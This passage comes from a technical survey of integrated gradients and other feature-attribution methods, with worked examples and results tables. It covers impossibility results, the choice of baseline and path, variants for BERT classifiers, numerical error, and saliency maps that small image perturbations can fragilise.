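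The simplest case has one feature. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), because there is no other feature to share the difference with. The score depends on the output at two points only, so it can't show how the function slopes at x. Here are three functions with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
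| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second function is the saturated example on which integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient. The score of 1 correctly accounts for the output's rise from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A score of zero can also mislead, because the model may still be sensitive to the feature near the input. The function |x − 1| outputs 1 at both the baseline 0 and the input 2, so its IG score is 0, although its slope at 2 is 1.

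### Two tasks, framed as hypothesis tests

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that "understanding a model" is not well defined until the user names a concrete task. They study two:

- In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether the output increases or decreases with a feature. A loan applicant might ask how a higher income would affect the predicted probability of default.
- In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output depends on a feature at all. A developer might ask whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

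Both tasks concern the model's behaviour near the input, as feature j varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ for a chosen distance δ.

Each task becomes a hypothesis test. In the spurious-feature task, the null hypothesis is that the output is constant over this interval, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The user sees only the scores and needs a rule for when to reject the null hypothesis, such as "reject if the score is larger than 0.1 in either direction". Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity, which here is unrelated to the sensitivity axioms, is the probability that the rule rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. For both, the theorem uses the lowest probability for any model in the class.

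A perfect rule would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Specificity and sensitivity always add up to 1 for random guessing.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the class of models must include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. Second, the baseline must lie outside the interval at least some of the time, since otherwise the score would depend only on the behaviour the user is asking about. The baseline can be a single point or a random draw, for instance from the training data. With random draws, completeness uses the difference between f(x) and the average output over the baselines.

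Bilodeau and colleagues also use a slightly stronger version of linearity than usual. It requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy this.

For any complete and linear method, and any rule that uses only its scores, the theorem states that

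specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores:

1. Choose how the function behaves inside the interval, for example flat.
2. Keep that part and bend the function outside the interval, until its average output over the baselines has any value you like.
3. The score is the output at x minus that average, so it can have any value too.
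4. Repeat this with a function that varies inside the interval, and bend it until its score matches the first one.
5. The rule gets the same score for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

For example, let the input be 2, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.5. Suppose the output is 1 at x = 2 and rises with a slope of 0.5 throughout the interval, so it is 0.75 at x = 1.5. Suppose also that the output falls linearly from 6 at x = 0 to 0.75 at x = 1.5. The score is 1 − 6 = −5, although increasing the feature near the input raises the output. A ReLU network with two hidden units can represent this function, so even a simple model can produce a misleading score.

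### Where the plain gradient succeeds

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds at the most local version of the recourse task, which is to determine whether the output is rising or falling right at the input, since the sign of the derivative gives the answer. Over a wider interval, the gradient can also fail. The rippled function from earlier, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), has a derivative of −9 at some points, though it rises overall across any interval much wider than a ripple.

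Scores and slopes can disagree even in functions without specially constructed bends. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple family of polynomials in which the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. (Their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline averages zero.) A coin flip would disagree half the time, so in this family the score may carry some information about the slope, but not enough to rely on. The signs disagree for x² − 3x at x = 2, for example, where the slope is 1 but the score from a baseline of 0 is −2.

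### Experiments on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often trained networks behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including a table of wine measurements and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks to high accuracy on each dataset and computed scores for various features. They then compared the scores with whether the network's output actually increased or decreased with the feature in the recourse task, and whether it stayed flat or varied in the spurious-feature task.

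The two complete and linear methods were integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages Shapley values over randomly drawn baselines. For comparison, the experiments also included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs at random variations of the input.

For integrated gradients and SHAP, the pairs of specificity and sensitivity were close to the line for random guessing, and accuracy was no better than guessing. Accuracy alone would have been misleading because the answers were unbalanced. If a network is flat in 80% of cases, always answering "flat" is right 80% of the time.

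These results are more worrying for users than the theorem, because they come from ordinarily trained networks that nobody had altered to mislead. But they apply only to the two tasks as defined, in which one feature changes over a limited range, and none of the networks was a text transformer.

### Does the worst case matter?

The theorem assumes the user knows little about the model. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's IG score by its change from the baseline gives the exact slope. The same works for ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero, because integrated gradients then equal gradient × input. The output of such a network can't bend between zero and the input, so the proof's construction is impossible. BERT has biases and many nonlinear layers, and nobody has shown that training restricts it enough to rule out misleading bends.

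Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how much the user has to know. They start with all the functions the model might be, given its prediction at the input, and keep only those that would have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is less able to fit random labels than the full set.

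By this standard, the plain gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. Altering such a function only in a tiny region around the input can change its slope at the input, so that slope gives no information about the output anywhere else. The gradient can still succeed at the most local recourse task because that task depends only on the slope at the input.

The gradient is informative if there are limits on both how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change, but a limit on steepness alone is not enough. The gradient is also informative if the developer guarantees that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues found a similar pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points. They did not analyse integrated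 gradients, and they expect that the results might differ because that method covers a larger region.

This weakens the case for replacing integrated gradients with the plain gradient, since both need assumptions about the model to support wider conclusions. Any finite limit on curvature makes the gradient informative in this sense, but Günther and colleagues can't yet measure how informative it is or say how low the limit must be to be useful.

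### Is it the wrong question?

A defender of integrated gradients can also reply that the method is meant to divide up the whole change in output from the baseline to the input, not to describe small changes around the input, so a score of 1 is correct for all three functions in the first table. Sarpong and Commey similarly attribute failures in general to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

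Sarpong and Commey also summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a faithfulness-style criterion together, so methods must disagree. That is looser than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved, which concerns what a user can infer about local behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to Sarpong and Commey's description. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features.

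The reply is correct about what the scores mean, but it rules out a common use of them, which is to predict the effect of changing a feature. A loan applicant with a negative score for income can't tell from it whether earning more would help or hurt. The reply works best when the user wants to know about the comparison with the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives a medical example where the baseline is a version of the patient's data without the disease. If that baseline were perfect, only features that the disease had changed could get nonzero scores, since integrated gradients give zero to unchanged features. A doctor who asks what distinguishes this patient from a healthy one is then asking about the whole change from the baseline to the patient's actual data.

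Text is a similar case, since people usually want to know the effect of removing a whole word. For a one-word review with the word's absence as the baseline, completeness makes the word's score equal to the effect of deleting it. When a review has more words, completeness guarantees only the sum of their scores, so a single word's score may differ from the effect of deleting that word. Researchers therefore have to test experimentally whether integrated gradients find the words that BERT relies on, for example by planting shortcuts in its training data.

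### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach once the task is clear: run the model on changed inputs and look at the outputs. For the spurious-feature task, one can try n values of the feature within the interval and conclude that the model uses the feature if the output ever changes. A flat model never triggers a false alarm, so specificity is 1. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, they show that a test with n runs can reach

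sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the scale of variation that the user wants to detect. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 44 runs give a sensitivity of 99%. A smaller ε or a steeper model requires more runs, because the variation may be confined to a smaller part of the interval.

The guarantee requires knowing L, which is hard to determine for a large network. The number of runs also grows with the number of features. At 44 runs per token, a 100-token review would need 4,400 runs. Integrated gradients scores all the tokens together in 20 to 300 forward and backward passes. Testing only a few suspicious words would take far fewer runs than testing every token.

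Queries that change one feature at a time can miss joint effects, just as deleting single features can. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Finding such effects requires changing features in combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Building scores from simpler functions

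Taimeskhanov and Garreau draw a different lesson from the one-feature case. They drop completeness, unlike Bilodeau and colleagues, who ask what complete scores can reveal, and construct attributions from indicator functions, the simplest models they can find. An indicator function outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it.

In their example with two features between 0 and 1, each feature's score is the width of the box along the other feature, or zero if the feature's own value lies outside the box's range. Suppose the box is 0.2 wide along x₁ and 0.9 wide along x₂. For an input inside the box, x₁ then scores 0.9 and x₂ scores 0.2. The condition on x₁ explains more because the condition on x₂ is nearly always met.

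To score a continuous model, they approximate it with a grid of small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there, and add up the scores. As the boxes shrink, this leads to the average-output score mentioned in the previous section, which for x₁ is

A₁ = ∫₀¹ F(x₁, y) dy

This is the value of a partial dependence plot, an older method that shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive an exact formula that sums the contributions of the regions where the network is linear.

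The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover these scores because they are not complete, but that alone doesn't make them better at revealing local behaviour. With a single feature, the score is F(x), which is even less informative than the difference from a baseline. The scores also violate sensitivity(b), so they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, for example, the second feature gets a score of 0.5.

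Their general framework is more flexible than this example, because it allows any weighting of the model's outputs, including negative weights. Giving a weight of 1/(2h) to the output just above x and −1/(2h) to the output just below it produces

(F(x + h) − F(x − h)) / (2h)

which is the average slope over a small interval. This score does answer a local recourse question, and computing it takes two queries to the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau have begun to study how to choose weights that do well on a given evaluation measure, but their main result is for linear models whose important features are already known.

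## Choosing the baseline, the path and the number of steps

To compute integrated gradients, a user has to choose a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and the number of points on that path at which to take the gradient. All three choices can change the scores. Completeness doesn't help the user choose the baseline or the path, because the exact scores satisfy it for any baseline and path.

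### Features that match the baseline

The integrated gradients formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* gives the example of a photograph of black jets. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients assigned little importance to the jets, although they were the objects the classifier had to recognize. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects.

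These guaranteed zeros can also distort comparisons between heatmaps, because pixels that score zero in both maps make the maps look more alike. Adebayo and colleagues found that trained networks and networks with random weights can produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the researchers who introduced integrated gradients, attribute this finding partly to the zeros.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, so that the attribution scores add up to roughly the output being explained. They say the baseline should also contain no signal at all. For example, someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope so that the model's output for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were used as the baseline, the explanation of an elephant picture would contain traces of the microscope.

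For a classifier with two classes, an output near zero can be the wrong target. If F is the probability that a film review is positive, an output near zero means that the model confidently classifies the baseline as negative. A neutral baseline would have a probability near 0.5, or equivalently a difference near zero between the two logits. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, choosing the baseline whose class probabilities are most nearly equal. But equal probabilities don't prove that the baseline contains no signal, since a review that calls a film "brilliant but unwatchable" might produce them too.

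### Zero vectors, padding, masks and unknown tokens

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Four candidates are in use or easy to construct:

| Baseline for each word | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Training tends to give unimportant words short vectors | It isn't a valid input |
| Padding token | It fills up short sentences and stands for no word | It gets little or no training, so its vector may happen to lie near a real word |
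| Mask token | BERT learned to treat it as a missing word | It still tells the model that a word belongs there, and some models have no such token |
| Unknown token | It stands for text that the vocabulary can't represent | It is rare in BERT, which splits unfamiliar words into pieces |

Sundararajan and colleagues made the argument for the zero vector. The argument has another weakness in BERT, because layer normalization can undo the shrinking of a vector toward zero. The zero vector and the padding token are the same baseline only in models whose padding vector is all zeros.

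Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* for using the mask token as the baseline. Training replaces random words with the mask, so its vector should ideally be no closer to one word than to another. Enguehard compared it with the padding token on BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. Each model had learned to classify film reviews from SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. One test measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-scoring 20% of words, where higher values are better. The table gives the results for integrated gradients, with the padding baseline first and the mask baseline second.

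| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.235, 0.345 | 0.117, 0.302 | 0.201, 0.307 |
| DistilBERT | 0.251, 0.445 | 0.186, 0.534 | 0.208, 0.341 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227, 0.405 | 0.169, 0.441 | 0.151, 0.354 |

Changing one token multiplied the result by 1.5 to 2.9. Enguehard also reports large gains in log-odds, the average change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability after replacing the top words. Those gains are harder to interpret because the log-odds test itself must have changed along with the baseline. Gradient × input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST-2 changed from −0.454 to −0.263. Its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092, so comprehensiveness is the fairer comparison.

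The result is good evidence for preferring the mask token to the padding token as a baseline on these classifiers. But Enguehard didn't test the unknown token, and all nine classifiers did the same task, judging whether English film reviews were positive or negative.

### Shifting the input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much can depend on where zero lies. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a copy for images coded from −1 to 0. The copy had the same weights, but they changed the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift:

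new bias = old bias − w · m

Here w is the unit's list of weights and m is the constant added to every image, which is −1 for each pixel. The two networks therefore gave the same output for every digit, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

The plain gradient produced identical heatmaps for both networks, and gradient × input produced different ones. The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. The heatmaps differed when the baseline was a vector of zeros but were identical when it was a black image. This is because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which the shift changed from 0 to −1.

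The network F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) shows why. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), its IG scores are 0.4 and 0.6. If we subtract 1 from both features and adjust the bias to compensate, the input becomes (0, 2) and the network becomes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), which still outputs 1. If the baseline stays at (0, 0), the first feature now equals its baseline value, and the scores become 0 and 1. Shifting the baseline to (−1, −1) as well restores the original scores.

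An obvious reply is that the baseline should shift along with the data. In the second digit network a vector of zeros is a white image, so the two heatmaps compare the digit with different things. When the baseline moves too, the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ don't change, and neither do the derivatives at matching points on the line, so the scores must be identical. (This is a special case of affine scale invariance.)

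Kindermans and colleagues also tried adding a checkerboard pattern, instead of a constant shade, to every image. The checkerboard appeared in the heatmap even with the black baseline, because that baseline stayed uniform when the pattern was added to the images. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would have removed it from the heatmap.

The experiment is therefore a strong argument against choosing a baseline just because its values are zero, though it doesn't reveal an error in the IG formula. People can see that a white image is a strange baseline for white digits, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that such mistakes are harder to notice with audio and text.

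BERT allows a similar shift. Adding the same vector to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves their sums unchanged, so all the model's outputs stay the same. If the word embeddings are the input, a zero baseline now represents something different, and the scores can change. The mask token's embedding shifts with the others, so scores that use it as the baseline don't change.

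### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients avoid relying on one baseline by averaging over many. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, describe how the method, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, draws a baseline x′ and a position α on the line at random, many times over:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

One position on the path from each baseline is enough, so averaging over baselines needs no more gradients than ordinary IG with the same number of points. The exact scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

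For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), averaging the earlier scores from the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives 0.25 for the first feature and 0.75 for the second. The first feature now has a nonzero score even though its value matches the one in the second baseline.

Averaging over several baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include. For a film review, averaging over other reviews explains why this review scored differently from a typical one. That is a reasonable thing to explain, but it is different from what each word adds to an empty review. This method also compares each word with whatever word is in the same position in the other reviews.

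Averaging doesn't always help with images either. *Guided Integrated Gradients* compared heatmaps with regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an ImageNet classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 averaged over black and white, and 0.689 averaged over two random images. For a classifier of diabetic eye disease, the same changes lowered the result from 0.833 to 0.824 and then 0.791. (The test measures agreement with people, not faithfulness.)

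### Discretized IG keeps the path near real words

Halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token lies a vector that belongs to no word, and BERT never saw anything like it in training. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may be unreliable. Their method, Discretized IG, replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. For each word in the sentence, it works backward from the word to the baseline:

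1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. In one set-up there were 500 of them.
2. Adjust each neighbour so that every number in its vector lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Numbers already in that range stay as they are. Any other number is set to the word's value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of points.
3. Choose the neighbour that needed the smallest adjustment as the anchor. (A second version chooses the one with the most numbers already in range.)
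4. Use the adjusted anchor as the next point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor until there are m points.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, and add up the results.

For a word at (0.8, 0.6), with a baseline of (0, 0) and m = 10, a neighbour at (0.5, 0.7) has its first coordinate in range, but its second is above 0.6 and becomes 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54. The next point is (0.5, 0.54), which is 0.16 from the neighbour, a real word. A neighbour at (0.7, −0.1) would have to move 0.64, so the search chooses the first neighbour.

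After the adjustment in step 2, the points are close to words but are not words themselves. For BERT on SST-2, the average distance from a point to the nearest word was 0.302 on the straight line and 0.173 or 0.249 on the new paths, depending on the version.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method with the padding baseline on the same three models and three datasets that Enguehard later used. The table gives log-odds for integrated gradients first and the better version of Discretized IG second. More negative values are better.

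| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.670, −0.879 | −0.641, −1.152 | −0.789, −1.056 |
| DistilBERT | −0.950, −1.259 | −0.446, −0.878 | −0.424, −0.501 |
| RoBERTa | −0.738, −0.826 | −0.733, −0.683 | −0.368, −0.393 |

Discretized IG did better in eight of the nine cases. Annotators who ranked highlighted sentences from two of the datasets also preferred its explanations, though their preference is evidence only of plausibility.

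Closeness to real words may not explain the improvement. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from DistilBERT's whole vocabulary, log-odds on IMDB still reached −0.834, most of the way from −0.446 to −0.878. The correlation between closeness to words and log-odds averaged only 0.32, and for RoBERTa on IMDB it was negative.

Enguehard's results are a bigger problem for Discretized IG, because ordinary integrated gradients beat it on all nine combinations, in both log-odds and comprehensiveness, when the mask token was the baseline. The bent path seems to have compensated for a poor baseline, and a better baseline made it unnecessary.

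Because the path bends, the method also violates two axioms. Two interchangeable embedding coordinates can be equal at both ends of the path but differ at an anchor in between, so the method doesn't preserve symmetry. Rescaling one coordinate in every embedding can change which words are nearest, so affine scale invariance fails too. Completeness holds for the exact integral, but adding points makes the path longer instead of sampling the same path more finely. The completeness error for DistilBERT on SST-2 grew from 2.3% with 10 points to 11.0% with 300. Inserting midpoints between the existing points reduces this error.

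*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tries to fix the uneven spacing. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line, moves each to the nearest word, and then adjusts its coordinates to keep the path monotone.

### Sequential IG moves one word at a time

Integrated gradients move every word toward the baseline at once. Enguehard's concern is that the half-erased sentences in between may have no clear meaning, or a different meaning from the original. In Sequential IG, all the words except one keep their true embeddings, while the remaining word moves in a straight line from the mask to its own embedding. If x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, the score for the jth number in that word's embedding is

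SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⁱᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

Enguehard adds up these numbers to get one score per word, then divides all the scores by a common factor. The next table shows comprehensiveness averaged over Enguehard's nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized IG | 0.24 | 0.27 |
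| Sequential IG | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Sequential IG had the best average with either baseline, and its average barely changed between the two. With masks, its lead over ordinary integrated gradients was small. It scored higher in seven of the nine cases and lower for RoBERTa on IMDB (0.404 against 0.441) and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes (0.331 against 0.341).

Sequential IG needs a separate integral for every word. On SST-2, where sentences average about 25 words, 10 steps per word take as long as 250 steps of ordinary IG. With BERT, Sequential IG at 10 steps per word still did slightly better than ordinary IG, with a comprehensiveness of 0.373 against 0.352. Explaining 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews took about five days on one GPU.

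Most of this computation is unnecessary. Completeness applies to each word separately:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the change in the output when only that word is masked, which the model can compute directly without gradients. The word scores are therefore occlusion scores, apart from the common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking, and errors in the integral. For a 25-word sentence, occlusion takes 26 runs of the model, while Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and backward passes.

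This also helps to explain the good results, because sequential IG measures the effect of removing one word and the tests measure the effect of removing several. Sequential IG is also likely to fail where occlusion fails, for example by giving an attribution of zero to each of two words of praise when either one is enough to push the output to its maximum.

The scores no longer add up to the difference in the model's output between the sentence and a fully masked version of it. Enguehard reports a gap of 4.82 for BERT on SST-2, compared with 0.304 for ordinary IG with the same 50 steps. Symmetry can also fail for single numbers in the embeddings of different words. Enguehard concludes that the method doesn't preserve symmetry, but the example given, a model that treats two identical words interchangeably, doesn't show this. Masking either word has the same effect, so both get the same score.

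### Paths that adapt to the model

Guided IG, a method for images, uses the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it computes the gradient and moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives, for example the lowest 10%, toward their values in the input, leaving the others for later steps. This is meant to avoid points where irrelevant pixels have large derivatives and pick up spurious scores.

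In the comparison with regions marked by people, this method raised the ImageNet result with a black baseline from 0.655 to 0.712, but lowered the result on the eye images from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to meet the straight line at 20 points raised the eye result to 0.863, so the number of these points is another setting to choose.

Guided IG keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. *Guided Integrated Gradients* leaves additivity, a part of linearity, for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. Take a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

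| Function | Order in which the features move | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Together, because their derivatives are always equal | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3x₁ | x₂, then x₁ | 3 and 0 |
| x₁x₂ + 3x₁ | x₂, then x₁ | 4 and 0 |

Linearity would require attributions of 3.5 and 0.5 for the sum. Affine scale invariance also fails, because changing a feature's units changes its derivative and therefore its place in the order.

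*IG2* (2024) points out that the guided path also stays inside the box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. A pixel that is black in both therefore stays black along the whole path and still gets an attribution of zero.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* proposes Geodesic IG, whose paths can leave that box. The method defines a path's length by how much the output rises and falls along it, and looks for the shortest path. Black pixels can receive a nonzero score because their values can change along the path and then return to black. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, Geodesic IG did better than integrated gradients on both comprehensiveness and log-odds.

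Geodesic IG is not guaranteed to keep all the axioms of IG, although the paper states that it does. The path depends on the model, so the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sums of their scores. A path that leaves the box can also violate sensitivity(a), as the detour around a square did earlier. Many paths can be shortest, because every path along which the output only rises has the same length. Without a rule for choosing among them, symmetric features need not get equal scores.

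The paper also proposes a new axiom, that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the absolute change in the output, and claims that only Geodesic IG satisfies it. But no path method can satisfy it for every model. For the model 2x₁ − x₂, any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The axiom may not be desirable either, since reviews often contain some words that raise the output and others that lower it.

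### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients were meant to solve saturation by including the part of the path where the output changes, but they also include the part where it doesn't. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much that second part contributes by dividing the path where the output had made 90% of its total change. For the image classifier Inception v3, that point was on average only 28% of the way from the baseline to the input.

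By completeness, the scores from the remaining 72% of the path add up to 10% of the total, but their L2 norm was on average 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. The sum is small because positive and negative scores cancel. The output is flat in the direction of the path but can still be steep in other directions, so individual pixels still accumulate scores.

Such scores aren't necessarily noise. Suppose a logit includes the term 5(x₃ − x₄), and both features rise from 0 to 1 together. The term is zero all along the line, but x₃ scores 5 and x₄ scores −5. Both scores are correct, since setting only x₃ back to 0 would lower the logit by 5, and setting only x₄ back would raise it by 5.

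Miglani and colleagues therefore tested the two parts separately. For faithfulness, they deleted pixels in order of their scores, starting from the top and then from the bottom, and measured the gap between the resulting output curves. For stability, they added small random changes to the image and recorded the largest relative change in the scores. These are the results for Inception v3:

| Part of the path | Gap between curves (higher is better) | Change in scores (lower is better) |
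|---|---|---|
| First 90% of the change in output | 0.284 | 0.534 |
| Last 10% | 0.157 | 0.671 |
| Whole path | 0.249 | 0.571 |

The order was the same for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing the usual scores with those from the first part of the path alone, which add up to 90% of the change in output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also proposes concentrating on the region where the logit changes fastest. Miglani and colleagues tested only image classifiers with a baseline of zeros, so their results don't show how large the effect is in BERT.

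Explaining the probability instead of the logit can reduce the problem. In a model with one logit, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is small where p is close to 1. This factor is the same for every feature at a single input but varies along a path, so integrated gradients can rank the features differently for the probability and the logit.

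### How many steps?

Completeness provides a check on the numerical integral. The relative error is

|Σᵢ IGᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps if the attributions don't roughly add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

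More steps don't always reduce the error. For ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) at (1, 3), the unit is on only for the last fifth of the line, and the correct total is 1:

| Steps | Points where the unit is on | Total of the scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.67 | 67% |

Makino and colleagues found the same kind of fluctuation in transformers. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, on SST-2 and two datasets of news texts, with 100 randomly chosen examples for each pairing of model and dataset. For each example, they recorded the smallest number of steps that brought the error within 5%. For the larger BERT model on one news dataset, this number was at most 100 for about 60 of the 100 examples and at most 1,000 for 98 of them. But some examples had errors above 700% even with 5,000 steps.

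They explain this by the shape of the gradient along the path. It is close to zero most of the way and changes sharply in a few narrow places, which differ from one example to the next. If all the points miss such a place, the sum misses a large part of the integral. In one case, 270 steps missed a peak that 870 steps caught. (A very large relative error can also occur simply because the outputs at the input and the baseline are almost equal, which makes the denominator tiny.)

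Earlier text studies, however, usually fixed the number of steps for a whole model or dataset. Makino and colleagues list 10 to 300 steps for Sanyal and Ren, 50 or 250 for Enguehard, and 100 or 1,000 for a study of planted shortcuts by Bastings and colleagues. They recommend doubling the number for each example until the error settles. This is safer than stopping when the error first falls below 5%, which can happen by chance, as it does with five steps in the table.

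### What a small error leaves open

The check covers only the total, so errors in individual scores can cancel. If the software doubled both scores in the example with 5 and −5, the total would still be right. If these errors come from using too few steps, doubling the number of steps will usually change the individual scores, so it helps to compare those as well as the total.

Beyond a certain point, reducing the error further doesn't seem to improve the explanations. For DistilBERT on SST-2, Sanyal and Ren reduced the error of integrated gradients from 8.1% with 10 steps to 0.7% with 300, but log-odds got slightly worse, going from −0.984 to −0.940. In Enguehard's tests on BERT, going from 50 to 250 steps barely changed the results, while using masks instead of padding as the baseline raised comprehensiveness by about half.

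The completeness check also cannot detect a bad baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline. Suppose someone explains a model's prediction for the review "The plot was dull" using "The film was dull" as the baseline. With enough steps, the error can be made arbitrarily small. But "dull" scores exactly zero because it appears in both sentences, and the whole difference in output is attributed to "plot".

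## How the scores respond to changes in the input and in the model

Another way to check an attribution method is to change the input or the model and see whether the scores respond as they should. Nielsen and colleagues want a heatmap to stay much the same when a small change to an image doesn't affect the prediction, but to change clearly when a small change alters the prediction. Heatmaps should also change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Critics have found cases where the scores change when they shouldn't or stay the same when they should change.

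### Nearly invisible changes to an image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an explanation fragile if two images look the same to people and get the same predicted label but have very different heatmaps. They searched for such pairs using the image classifier SqueezeNet and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They altered each photograph in 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changed the heatmap. They limited how far each pixel could differ from its original value, for example to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. From the altered images that still got the original label, they kept the one whose heatmap had changed most.

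"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" (Ghorbani et al., 2019) shows that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can alter the saliency scores without changing the predicted class. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. The attack worked on the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb. Across the 512 photographs tested, the model's confidence barely changed.

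Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 also changed the scores, leaving fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The heatmaps look more stable than this figure suggests because their overall shape mostly survived.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the heatmap match a picture of their choice. Starting from an image x, they searched for a similar image x̃ that minimizes

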